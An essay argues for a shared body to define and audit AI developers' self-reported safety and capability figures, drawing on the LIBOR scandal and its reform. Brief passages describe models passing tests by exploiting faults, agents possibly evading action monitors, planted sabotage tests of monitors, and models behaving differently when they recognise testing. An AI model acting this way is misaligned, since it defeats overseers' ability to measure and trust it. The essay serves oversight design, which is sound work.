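# A shared oversight body for the safety and capability data that AI developers report

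## Why figures that firms report about themselves need an overseer

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a set of interest rates that a group of large banks produced every working day by reporting their own borrowing costs. Lenders and traders worldwide used it in loans, mortgages and derivatives, and by 2012 contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it. For years some of the banks submitted false figures, and the trade association that ran the rate did not stop them.

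Companies that build advanced AI now publish figures about themselves too, from test scores to counts of safety incidents, and outsiders often cannot check them. A shared oversight body could address this by defining the figures, collecting them from competing firms and examining how each firm arrived at its own. LIBOR had a weak body of this kind and later a much stronger one, but the benchmark was still discontinued.

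### The question put to the banks

The British Bankers' Association (BBA), a trade association, published LIBOR in ten currencies and for fifteen borrowing periods, from overnight to one year. *Final Notice* (2012), the case against Barclays by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, describes what the banks had to report. From 1998, each bank on a panel gave the rate at which it could borrow a reasonable amount from other banks if it asked for offers just before 11 a.m. London time. A bank need not have borrowed anything that morning, and its answer was a judgement by the staff who managed its cash. The data company Thomson Reuters dropped the highest and lowest answers, averaged the rest, and published the result next to every bank's own answer.

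Barclays also traded derivatives whose payments depended on LIBOR, and its traders asked the staff who submitted the bank's rates for numbers that suited them. The Financial Services Authority counted at least 173 such requests about US dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009. On Friday 10 March 2006, one trader wrote that his desk had about $80 billion resetting on the Monday. One basis point (0.01 percentage points) on that amount over three months is worth about $2 million (80 billion × 0.0001 × ¼). On the Monday, the submitter told another trader that he would put in 4.90 per cent, "altho 91 is what I should be posting".

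Investigators compared 111 such requests with what Barclays then submitted. About 70 per cent of the submissions were consistent with the request, 14 per cent were not, and the rest were unclear. A consistent submission proves little on its own, because the market may have moved the same way that day. One submitter thought he could justify his figures from market data even on days when he may have taken a request into account. A figure falsified by one basis point was still well within the range of honest answers.

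The financial crisis brought a different motive. Each bank's submission was public, and a high one suggested that other banks would not lend to it. In September 2007 a Bloomberg article noted that Barclays had the highest three-month figures in three currencies and asked what was wrong at the bank. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to lower their figures. On 29 November 2007 a submitter saw one-month dollars on offer at 5.60 per cent and meant to submit 5.50. Colleagues on a conference call overruled him, and Barclays submitted 5.30. The following week a submitter warned by email that the banks were contributing "patently false rates". Yet Barclays's submissions remained among the highest on the panel throughout, and its staff believed that the other banks were understating their borrowing costs by more. If they were right, the press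 was criticising one of the less inaccurate submitters.

The US derivatives regulator also found both motives. CFTC's *Release Number 6289-12* records a $200 million penalty against Barclays, on top of the £59.5 million the bank paid in Britain. UBS and the Royal Bank of Scotland were penalized next. In February 2013, the Treasury Committee's chairman said in UK Parliament's *Treasury Committee publishes FSA's response to its LIBOR report* (2013) that the rigging of important rates appeared to have been pervasive in the industry.

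### Why the trade association did not stop it

After the Barclays case, the government asked Martin Wheatley, who was about to head a new regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to review LIBOR. Members of Parliament wanted him to consider whether a trade association should sponsor the rate, according to Pinsent Masons' *Treasury Committee suggests higher fines and criminal sanctions for LIBOR manipulation*. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) concluded that it should not. The BBA, the trade association in question, lobbied for the same banks whose figures it oversaw. One of its committees was responsible for defining the rate, scrutinising submissions and disciplining submitters, and the committee's membership overlapped substantially with the banks that supplied the figures. The BBA did not publish the committee's membership or a record of the submissions it had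 queried. Nobody systematically examined the controls inside the banks.

The BBA did investigate once, opening a consultation in June 2008 after press reports had cast doubt on LIBOR. Barclays' reply came from the manager who had been telling submitters to lower their rates, and it did not mention those instructions. In August the BBA announced that all the contributing banks were confident in their own submissions, and it kept the existing process, in effect taking the banks at their word. Lehman Brothers collapsed the next month, and the instructions at Barclays started again. The BBA later issued terms that required banks to audit their submission process. Barclays signed them but changed nothing, and it had no controls specific to LIBOR until December 2009.

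The public regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), did little better. The law did not make it responsible for regulating LIBOR submissions or administration, although its general principles of conduct did apply to the banks. *A review of the extent of awareness within the FSA* (2013), by the regulator's own auditors, covered about 97,000 documents from January 2007 to May 2009. It found 74 sets of communications that pointed to deliberately low submissions or could have been read that way, including 26 that did so directly. It found no mention of the traders' requests. Staff were busy with whether banks would survive, and they had an innocent explanation for strange LIBOR figures, since lending between banks had dried up and even honest submissions varied widely. The auditors concluded that staff should also have asked whether some banks were lying.

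### The reform, and the end of the rate

Wheatley decided against scrapping LIBOR because too many contracts depended on it and a hasty replacement could have disrupted markets. He also decided against handing it to the state. HM Treasury's review argued that a private administrator would have more reason to keep the rate useful to its users, provided that it had legal backing. His ten-point plan therefore called for a new administrator, regulation of both submission and administration, and a criminal offence of making false statements to set a benchmark.

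Much of the plan concerned the evidence behind banks' figures. Banks were to start with their own transactions, then use trades they had seen others make, then quotes from third parties, and use expert judgement only when they had none of these. The new administrator would introduce an industry-led code of conduct that called for record-keeping and regular external audits of the banks, and the regulator could endorse the code as guidance alongside its own rules. The plan would end rates that had too few trades behind them. It would also delay publication of each bank's figures by three months, so that a high submission would not make the news the next day. Wheatley accepted some loss of transparency because daily publication had given banks a reason to lie.

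A separate oversight committee would be responsible for the definition and the code, examine unusual submissions and impose minor sanctions, referring serious breaches to the regulator. It would include people from outside the panel banks and publish its minutes and its members' conflicts of interest. The regulator would have no seat on the committee, because it could not easily supervise a body it belonged to.

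Regulation of LIBOR began in April 2013, according to LexBlog's *House of Commons oral evidence on the manipulation of benchmarks* (2014). A tendering committee chose ICE Benchmark Administration, part of the exchange operator Intercontinental Exchange, to run the benchmark from 1 February 2014. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *LIBOR Administrator change to ICE Benchmarks from BBA LIBOR* (2014) told companies to expect new governance but, at first, the same method of collecting rates. The reform separated four roles that any such scheme has to fill.

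| Role | What it does | LIBOR before the reform | LIBOR after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitter | Reports data about itself | Panel banks, at most 18 per currency, with no LIBOR-specific regulation | Panel banks, under regulation and a code of conduct with external audit |
| Administrator | Collects the data, computes and publishes the result | A subsidiary of the BBA, with Thomson Reuters doing the calculation | ICE Benchmark Administration |
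| Oversight committee | Reviews definitions, submitters' conduct and the administrator's work | A BBA committee with unpublished membership | A committee of submitters, users, independent directors and other experts |
| Public regulator | Makes rules and punishes breaches under the law | None for LIBOR as such | Financial Conduct Authority |

In a press release reproduced in Finextra's *ICE publishes Libor roadmap*, ICE promised to base LIBOR on transactions as far as possible, with a fixed sequence of fallback methods for days when there were too few. But banks had largely stopped making the loans to one another that LIBOR was meant to measure. The FCA recounts that in 2017 it and the Financial Policy Committee noted that LIBOR increasingly lacked active underlying markets. Users moved to risk-free rates, which administrators compute from actual overnight transactions. FX News Group's *FCA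 confirms end of US dollar LIBOR bank panel* describes clearing houses converting their contracts in bulk. For older contracts, the administrator kept publishing a few "synthetic" settings that needed no submissions from banks. The regulator intended these as "a temporary bridge", according to ICMA's *The cessation of synthetic US dollar LIBOR*. The administrator published the last of them on 30 September 2024.

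It is hard to measure how much more honest the reform made the banks, because no record exists of the true answer to a hypothetical question. The reform certainly gave them less room to lie, but it could not create the loans needed to check their answers. An overseer of AI figures will face the same limit wherever there is no record to check a figure against.

### What AI developers report about themselves

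Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. They run model evaluations, which are tests that give a model a series of tasks and score the results. Some evaluations measure useful skills, such as programming, while others look for dangerous ones, such as breaking into computer systems. A developer usually publishes results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its abilities, its limits and the precautions around it. The developer also has a safety framework, its own policy on how dangerous a model may become before the company must add protections or hold the model back.

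*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme for reporting such information, divided into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. It sorts the information largely by who should receive it. For instance, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details of development. An overseer also has to ask who could check a figure, and for that purpose it helps to distinguish four kinds of figures.

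Test results are the easiest figures to reproduce, because anyone with access to a released model and a public test can rerun the test. This check fails when the test is secret, the model is unreleased, or the developer did not describe the tools and computing time it gave the model. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, says that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report.

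Outsiders can see only part of how safeguards perform and what incidents occur. They can attack a public chatbot to see whether its refusals hold, but they cannot count the alarms that went off inside the company, or those that should have gone off and didn't. Stanford HAI reports 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024. The rise probably reflects some mix of more harm and better record-keeping. Public incident databases record harms that have come to light, but Kolt and colleagues point out that they do not track near misses.

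Outsiders cannot reproduce the figures a company reports about its internal use of AI, such as the share of its research that its own models carry out. They would need the company's work logs, and they would have to agree with the company on what counts as the model's work when a person set the task and corrected the result.

Resources are the computing power, staff and money that a company puts into training and into safety. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the total from data centres or accounts, but they cannot see how the company divides it. Stanford HAI finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts (a measure of model size).

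An AI overseer could check many of these figures more easily than the BBA could check LIBOR. Whether an incident happened is a matter of fact, and computing time is logged, so an auditor with access could compare the figures with records. The share of research done by models looks more like LIBOR, because it depends on the judgement of people whose employer has an interest in the answer.

Companies have a motive to report high scores for some skills and low scores for others. A high score in programming wins customers, while a high score in a dangerous skill can oblige the company to delay a product. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that draws on the work of the campaign group the Midas Project, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant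 capabilities". Karnofsky also said he did not believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. His remarks are good evidence that the motive exists, but they do not show that any reported figure was false.

### How a reported figure misleads

False reporting means stating a number that the submitter does not believe, as Barclays did with its 4.90. None of the AI cases that Gallagher collects involves a number shown to be invented. The closest is a disputed statement by Google. In February 2026 the company released an updated "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini model that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, where the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older model and that the older evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google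 released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers from the release dates and the size of the jump that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. This may be right, but it is a guess, and someone with access to Google's records could have settled the matter quickly.

Companies that report selectively publish true numbers but leave out the inconvenient ones. Almost all the leading developers publish results on capability tests, according to Stanford HAI, while their reporting on tests of responsible behaviour "remains spotty". A company can also be selective about where its own limit applies. In its framework of August 2025, xAI ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher writes, xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9 per cent, and said that the limit did not cover a model designed for coding. A later model scored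 49 per cent, which was within the limit, but an outsider has no way to know how many versions or test settings the company tried before getting that score.

Honest figures can also mislead when firms measure different things under the same name. In banking, for example, banks reported for LIBOR the rate they would pay to borrow euros, while for EURIBOR, its continental counterpart, they reported the rate at which one hypothetical "prime" bank was offering euros to another. A weak bank could truthfully give two different numbers on the same morning. Among AI developers, one company might count an incident whenever a model attempts something forbidden, and another only when harm follows. The first company would then look more dangerous even though it was more careful.

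Loose wording causes the same trouble inside a single firm. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it rated the model "High" for cyber capability, and critics said that under OpenAI's framework this rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. As Gallagher observes, no independent body existed to decide who was right before the model shipped.

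Records, audits and penalties work against false figures. The overseer also needs a list, fixed in advance, of what every firm must report, to prevent selective reporting, and common definitions for figures that are not comparable. But an outsider may be unable to tell these problems apart. If an independent laboratory gets a lower score than the developer published, the developer may have lied, picked its best run, or used a different set-up in good faith. The British regulator faced this problem in 2008, when a real breakdown in the market made it harder to detect that some banks were slightly distorting their answers.

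AI had few of LIBOR's later institutions in early 2026. It had submitters and the beginnings of public regulation. Two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But no common administrator collected the figures and no oversight committee was responsible for what they meant, so each company wrote its own definitions. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner framework to satisfy the law and kept its detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably have passed it.

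## Deciding what developers report and defining each figure

A shared body would have to write common definitions before it could collect anything. The work begins with a question that somebody needs answered, such as how much of a company's AI research its own models do. Forecasters have mostly relied on substitutes, such as the computing power that goes into models or the length of the tasks they can finish. _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, warns of "streetlighting", the habit of extending whichever trend is easiest to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models, cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

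### From a question to a figure

A developer might report, for example, how often its AI agents try to do something the company has forbidden. An agent is a model that works through a task on a computer in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. The committee has to settle seven things before two companies can give comparable answers.

1. The unit is what the firm counts. An agent that tries one forbidden command forty times in an hour has made forty attempts or caused one incident.
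2. The population is everything the firm has to look at, and it supplies the denominator of any rate. It might cover every agent in the company or only those on one internal platform.
3. The sampling rule determines which cases the firm examines when it cannot examine them all. A random draw by the administrator is safer than the firm's own selection.
4. The rater is the person or model that decides whether a case counts.
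5. The period should be long enough to smooth out an odd week, and the committee should fix it in advance so that no firm can pick a good one.
6. The error range covers both the luck of the sample and the rater's mistakes.
7. The revision rule lays down who may correct a published figure, and how the firm recalculates old values when a definition changes.

The rule for scoring a case needs the same care. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained horizons of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring rule.

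A made-up test shows how scoring can matter this much. A model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person ten hours. It solves 50 properly, fails 30, and passes the other 20 by exploiting a fault in the test, for example by finding a stored answer. If the tester counts those 20 as failures, the success rate is 50 per cent and the time horizon is ten hours. Dropping them gives a success rate of 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 per cent, and counting them as passes gives 70 per cent. Suppose that success falls by five percentage points each time the tasks double in length. The time horizon is then about 57 hours (two and a half doublings) if the 20 are dropped, and 160 hours (four doublings) if they count as passes. A committee that chose the scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore choose which of the three time horizons to report.

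### Ranking the evidence

After the LIBOR scandal, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of market regulators, published nineteen principles for financial benchmarks in July 2013. Under these principles, an administrator should design a benchmark that reliably represents what it is supposed to measure, publish the method, and consult users before making material changes to it. One principle ranks the inputs much as Wheatley had, with a submitter's own transactions first, followed by other firms' transactions, transactions in related markets, binding offers to buy or sell, and finally expert judgement. Because markets differ, IOSCO let administrators vary the order, but it wanted them to publish the order they used and disclose how far each result relied on judgement.

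ICE Benchmark Administration adopted a three-level sequence of methods for LIBOR submissions. A bank with enough eligible transactions submitted their volume-weighted average, with more weight for trades close to 11 a.m. If it had too few, it derived a rate from its recent transactions, adjusted for later market movements, or interpolated between borrowing periods for which it had data. Only a bank that could do neither used expert judgement, and it had to follow a procedure agreed with the administrator beforehand.

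An AI body could use a similar ranking.

| Level | Reformed LIBOR | Counterpart at an AI developer | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank's own transactions | Logs that computers write during the work, such as agent actions, computing jobs and blocked commands | Someone still has to decide which logged jobs count as, say, safety work |
| 2 | Rates derived from earlier or neighbouring transactions | A random sample of work records, which a rater classifies under a written rule | The rater makes mistakes, and some work leaves no record |
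| 3 | Expert judgement | Estimates by staff and managers | People misjudge their own work, and their employer has an interest in the answer |

There is good reason to put staff estimates last. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but that is no reason to think people now judge their own speed better.

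The parallel with banking is weaker at the top of the table. The rate on a loan, say 5.30 per cent, directly measures a borrowing cost, but no single log entry directly measures a share of research. The figures that people most want from AI developers will usually have to come mainly from the second level, so they will depend heavily on the sample and the rater.

### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

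On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published figures on its own AI research and development (R&D) and suggested that other developers do the same. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) describes measurements of how much of the work AI leads, how the company oversees its agents, and how much computing power goes into AI R&D. Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

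The word "leads" comes from a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. Epoch listed more than sixty tasks in AI research, from generating ideas to monitoring training runs, and rated how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic labels the scale's levels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
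| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review all of it |
| AL3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| AL4, leads | Most of the task from start to finish, after a general request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the results |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

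Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", which puts them at the third level of evidence. Anthropic's method was more systematic. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the announcement, reports that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. Claude did at least AL3 work on more than 90 per cent of the total, and AL5 work on none of it.

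These numbers put roughly two thirds of Anthropic's research at AL3, just below the level at which work counts towards the headline figure. The scale doesn't specify how many corrections a person can make before "supervising" becomes "close direction". If a different reading moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26 per cent to about 32. Engadget also quotes Anthropic as saying that at this level the AI "can complete" most of a task, while Epoch's version has the AI "completing" it. A company whose staff still do work that Claude could do would get different figures from the two wordings, because only the first counts what the AI is able to do but hasn't done.

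The share of work led by AI also depends on how the work is weighted. A laboratory might do only two kinds of work: 600 small software repairs that take an hour each, all led by AI, and 50 research plans that take twenty hours each, all led by people. AI would then lead 92 per cent of the tasks, 50 per cent of the categories and 37.5 per cent of the hours. All three figures are accurate, so a company free to choose the weighting could report very different results. Hours are probably the best basis for a common figure, since one large project should not count the same as one small repair, but the committee would have to define the hours for work that no person did.

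Written records also capture some kinds of work better than others. A decision that two researchers reach in a corridor may leave no trace, and people presumably led it, so a sample of documents could overstate the share of work that AI leads. Comparisons over time are harder still. Anthropic's chart of automation levels goes back to August 2025, according to Engadget, but the tasks came from July 2026. Some of those tasks may exist only because agents made them practical, and some of what people did a year earlier may be missing from the list. Statisticians who measure inflation handle the same problem by updating their basket of goods on a schedule and running the old and new versions side by side for a while.

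Even a perfect measure of the share of work that Claude leads would be a poor proxy for the speed of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed speed directly, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. The share of work that Claude leads had meanwhile grown more than 26-fold in six months.

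### When the rater makes mistakes

Claude was rating work that Claude had done. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. How much this risk matters depends on how often Claude's ratings are wrong, which a committee can work out.

Suppose the rater examines 1,000 tasks and classes 260 of them as AI-led. Suppose also that it errs 10 per cent of the time in each direction, so that it misses a tenth of the tasks that AI did lead and wrongly adds a tenth of those that AI did not. If *p* is the true share, the observed share is

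0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

Setting this equal to 0.26 gives *p* = (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20, so AI led 200 of the 1,000 tasks. The rater found 180 of them and wrongly added 80 of the other 800, for a total of 260. The two kinds of mistake do not cancel out because there are four times as many tasks the rater could wrongly add as tasks it could miss.

The observed share is also subject to sampling error. Its standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent range of 2.7 points either way. Correcting for the rater's mistakes widens this to 3.4 points (2.7 ÷ 0.8), so the true share lies between about 16.6 and 23.4 per cent, below the reported 26 per cent. A larger sample would narrow the range but would not move its centre, because the rater would keep making the same mistakes. If the rater gives a single level to a whole category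 of tasks, the number of categories is the fairer sample size. With 378 categories, the range is 4.4 points either way even before correction.

Anthropic's February figure is evidence against the assumed 10 per cent. A rater that wrongly counted a tenth of the tasks that don't qualify would have reported at least 10 per cent in February, but the index was below 1 per cent. If the rater wrongly counts only 1 per cent of those tasks and still misses a tenth of the ones that do qualify, the true share in August was (0.26 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 28 per cent, and Anthropic understated it. But the rater may have been less accurate in August than in February. Raters are most likely to err on tasks near the line between collaborating and leading, and there were few of these in February but probably many by August.

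The way to find out is to have people rate a few hundred of the August tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Disagreement between raters helps show how often they err, even when nobody knows the right answers. For example, two raters who each independently err 10 per cent of the time will agree on 82 per cent of tasks (0.9² + 0.1²). But two copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, so close agreement between them would be weak evidence that their ratings are correct.

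### Blocked actions and safety computing

Anthropic's count of blocked agent actions comes directly from logs, but it is harder to interpret than the 26 per cent. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect. The monitor blocked about 21,000 actions that month, or about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

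A monitor that wrongly stopped one harmless action in 50,000 would produce 20,000 blocks a month even if no agent attempted anything dangerous. The count would fall if the agents behaved better, but also if they became better at evading the monitor or if engineers made it less strict. It also doesn't show what proportion of forbidden actions the monitor catches. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating this by instructing a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a sealed copy of the company's research environment, then reporting the percentage of attempts that the oversight system detects. This test does not measure how often models would attempt such things unprompted, so a committee would want both the detection rate and the number of blocks.

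A second monitoring system at Anthropic reads transcripts of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. Business Today reports that it flags one or two transcripts in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. A billion decisions a month is only about 230 million a week, or two to five per transcript, which is very few for an agent working through a long task. "More than a billion" may mean far more, or the two systems may cover different sets of agents. If each figure came with a stated population, readers could tell whether the systems cover the same agents.

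The computing figures have already caused confusion. Mint reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work, and that the share was about 12 per cent in the part of that R&D driven by AI. Ghaffary wrote in a Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring". This replaces R&D computing with all of the company's computing, and safety work with monitoring. If half of Anthropic's computing served customers and the other half went to AI R&D, for example, 6 per cent of the R&D half would be 3 per cent of the total. Safety work can also include research unrelated to monitoring.

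Anthropic calls the shares conservative and, as IT之家 notes, warns that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the shares do not measure its total effort on safety. The reporting period is a bigger problem. If safety work uses 6 units of computing out of 100 and the company starts a training run that needs another 50, the share falls to 4 per cent although nobody has cut any safety work. Measuring over a full quarter would reduce this distortion, and reporting the amount of computing as well as the share would reveal what remained. The committee would also need a rule for work with two purposes. Training a model to refuse requests from hackers makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could report that work under either heading.

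### Which other figures to ask for

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics in all. Five come from experiments on models, two from staff surveys, three from day-to-day operations and four from company accounts and organisation. The authors sort them by what they could reveal: the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress, and whether people's oversight of the research is keeping up. The division of computing power is on their list, so Anthropic's disclosure covers it in part. But the three kinds of measurement that Engadget describes leave out several others:

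- the proportion of AI-generated code and analysis that turns out to be defective, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it;
- the part AI plays in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model;
- the actions AI systems may take without a person's approval;
- the number of human researchers, and computing's share of total research spending.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the division of computing and the spending share relatively straightforward, while the study of defects would take the most effort. The easier figures are also more ambiguous. Computing's share of spending rises when AI replaces researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive. The defect rate is much closer to what an overseer wants to know. If AI leads more of the research each quarter and defects in lightly reviewed work stay rare, the company's oversight is probably adequate,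 but if defects rise too, people are approving work that they no longer check properly.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), focuses more on access. It finds that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". It recommends collecting existing indicators more systematically while developing new ones. It also cautions that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors ever faster, may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Chan and colleagues are more specific about who should do what. They suggest that governments receive the sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

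A new body could combine the two approaches. It could begin with a few figures that companies can mostly draw from existing records, such as the division of computing, the list of permitted actions and the number of blocked actions, and test the defect rate and the AI-led share with volunteers before requiring them. Five well-defined metrics would be better than fourteen loosely defined ones, because each loose definition lets a company choose the interpretation that favours it.

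### Bad definitions, and the problem of gaming

The committee can often recognise a bad definition without knowing the figure's true value. Competent raters may keep disagreeing even when they have the same records and written rule. The figure may jump when a company replaces its rating model, although the work has not changed. Careful journalists may restate it with the wrong denominator, as happened with the computing shares. Companies may put more and more of their work under "other", or make revisions that nearly always favour them. If a figure could double without anyone doing anything differently, collecting it is probably a waste of time.

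A more basic objection is that developers could game even good definitions. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become unreliable once people treat it as a target. A company could add a token human approval to fully automated work and report AL4 instead of AL5, or relabel ordinary product testing as safety work. A company might also want to overstate its automation, because a high level that worries a regulator may appeal to investors. NDTV notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment appeared.

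AI developers also face a kind of gaming that the banks never did. Chan and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so a safety score could mislead even if everyone at the company reported it honestly.

The main reply to the objection is that companies without fixed metrics have more freedom, because they can choose the figure, the definition and the week after seeing the results. With a fixed definition, a company that wants a better number at least has to do something specific that an auditor can look for. The committee can make manipulation harder by pairing figures so that dishonestly improving one tends to worsen the other. For example, a company that loosens its monitor to block fewer actions will also catch fewer of the planted sabotage attempts. The administrator can also draw the sample of tasks after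 the period ends, so that the company does not know in advance which records will count.

These replies are weaker once a figure has automatic consequences. If a law imposed new duties on any company whose AI led half of its research, many companies would probably report just under half, and the line between AL3 and AL4 is so blurred that it would be hard to prove them wrong. Figures that rest on a rater's judgement are better used to prompt questions than to trigger penalties, at least until the committee knows how often the rater is wrong.

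Definitions can fail even when no one games them. Epoch AI warns that future systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. Companies should therefore report how much of their agents' activity fits no category on the list. If that share rose, the committee would know that the list needs rewriting.

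## Choosing who may sit on the committee

The committee will spend much of its time on questions the written definitions leave open, such as how many corrections turn "supervising" into "close direction". Its answers will depend partly on who employs its members. ICE Benchmark Administration (IBA), the company that took over LIBOR in 2014, has published membership lists and rules for its oversight committees.

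### The two ICE committees

Besides LIBOR, ICE Benchmark Administration (IBA) took on the ICE Swap Rate, a benchmark for interest rate swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a floating one. The table compares the 18 people listed in IBA's *LIBOR Oversight Committee* (2018–19) with the nine listed in its *Oversight Committee* for the Swap Rate (2024–25).

| Seat | LIBOR, 2018–19 | Swap Rate, 2024–25 |
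|---|---|---|
| Banks that submit data | 4 | 0 |
| Trade associations | 4 | 0 |
| Financial intermediaries and asset managers | 1 | 3 |
| Market infrastructure, such as exchanges and trading venues | 2 | 2 |
| Independent directors of IBA | 2, including the chair | 0 |
| Other independent members | 1 | 4, including the chair |
| IBA's president | 1 | 0 |
| Central bank observers | 3 | 0 |

Barclays, Lloyds, Mizuho and UBS held the submitters' seats on the LIBOR committee. The US, British and Swiss central banks joined as observers in April 2014, according to the New York Fed's *The Structure of LIBOR Oversight, Submission and Consultation*. As Wheatley had advised, the Financial Conduct Authority is not on the list.

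The two independent directors were independent of the banks but sat on IBA's own board. One of the "market infrastructure" members was a director of ICE Futures US, which belongs to the same group as IBA. Including IBA's president, four people had ties to the administrator, as many as came from the submitting banks.

The Swap Rate committee has no submitters because in 2015 IBA stopped polling banks and began calculating the rate from quotes on electronic trading venues. Two venue executives now sit on the committee. Similarly, if an AI body came to rely on computing logs instead of developers' estimates, it would need someone who understands the logs, and that person might work for a cloud provider.

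*Committee Role, Procedures and Terms of Reference*, the January 2026 Swap Rate rules of ICE Benchmark Administration (IBA), leaves most appointments to IBA. IBA's board chooses the members and the chair on the advice of a nominating committee. IBA staff who do not work on the benchmark may sit on the committee but not vote. If the chair agrees beforehand, a member can occasionally send an alternate, who may vote. Members generally serve no more than nine consecutive years. They decide by simple majority, and the chair can break a tie.

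Parts of these rules would be risky to copy. The quorum is three, so two members could carry a decision. The committee has no budget, and the chair must ask IBA for money to hire an expert. The nominating committee may also remove a member if it thinks this would help the committee function. An older document, ICE Benchmark Administration's *Selection, Renewal and Replacement of Oversight Committee Members*, gives members six-month terms that renew automatically unless IBA objects. An administrator with that power can remove a critic within six months by objecting to the renewal. Nothing in the published record suggests that IBA did so, but an AI body should not depend on its administrator's restraint.

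The *Terms of Reference* from ICE Benchmark Administration (IBA) gave the LIBOR committee twelve duties. Most concerned the benchmark and IBA. The committee reviewed the definition and method every year, oversaw changes, checked that IBA followed its published method, read audit reports, approved the procedure for ending the rate, and judged whether conflicts of interest were material. Three duties concerned the banks. The committee oversaw their code of conduct, monitored their data and how IBA challenged it, and acted on breaches, reporting misconduct to the regulator. The Swap Rate committee has no code of conduct to enforce, but it must still report suspicious data. An AI body that collects figures from developers would need the longer LIBOR list.

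### What European law requires

Both lists of duties closely follow EU law. *Article 5 Oversight function requirements*, from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, sets out the article that requires a benchmark administrator to have a "permanent and effective oversight function" with nine responsibilities. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/1637* (2018) adds rules on membership. A critical benchmark, one whose failure could damage markets or the wider economy, needs a committee with at least two independent members, who may have no conflicts of interest and no other direct affiliation with the administrator. If a benchmark is built on submissions and its committee includes submitters or regulated users, members with conflicts of interest must make up less than a simple majority. People who help produce a benchmark may not vote on its committee.

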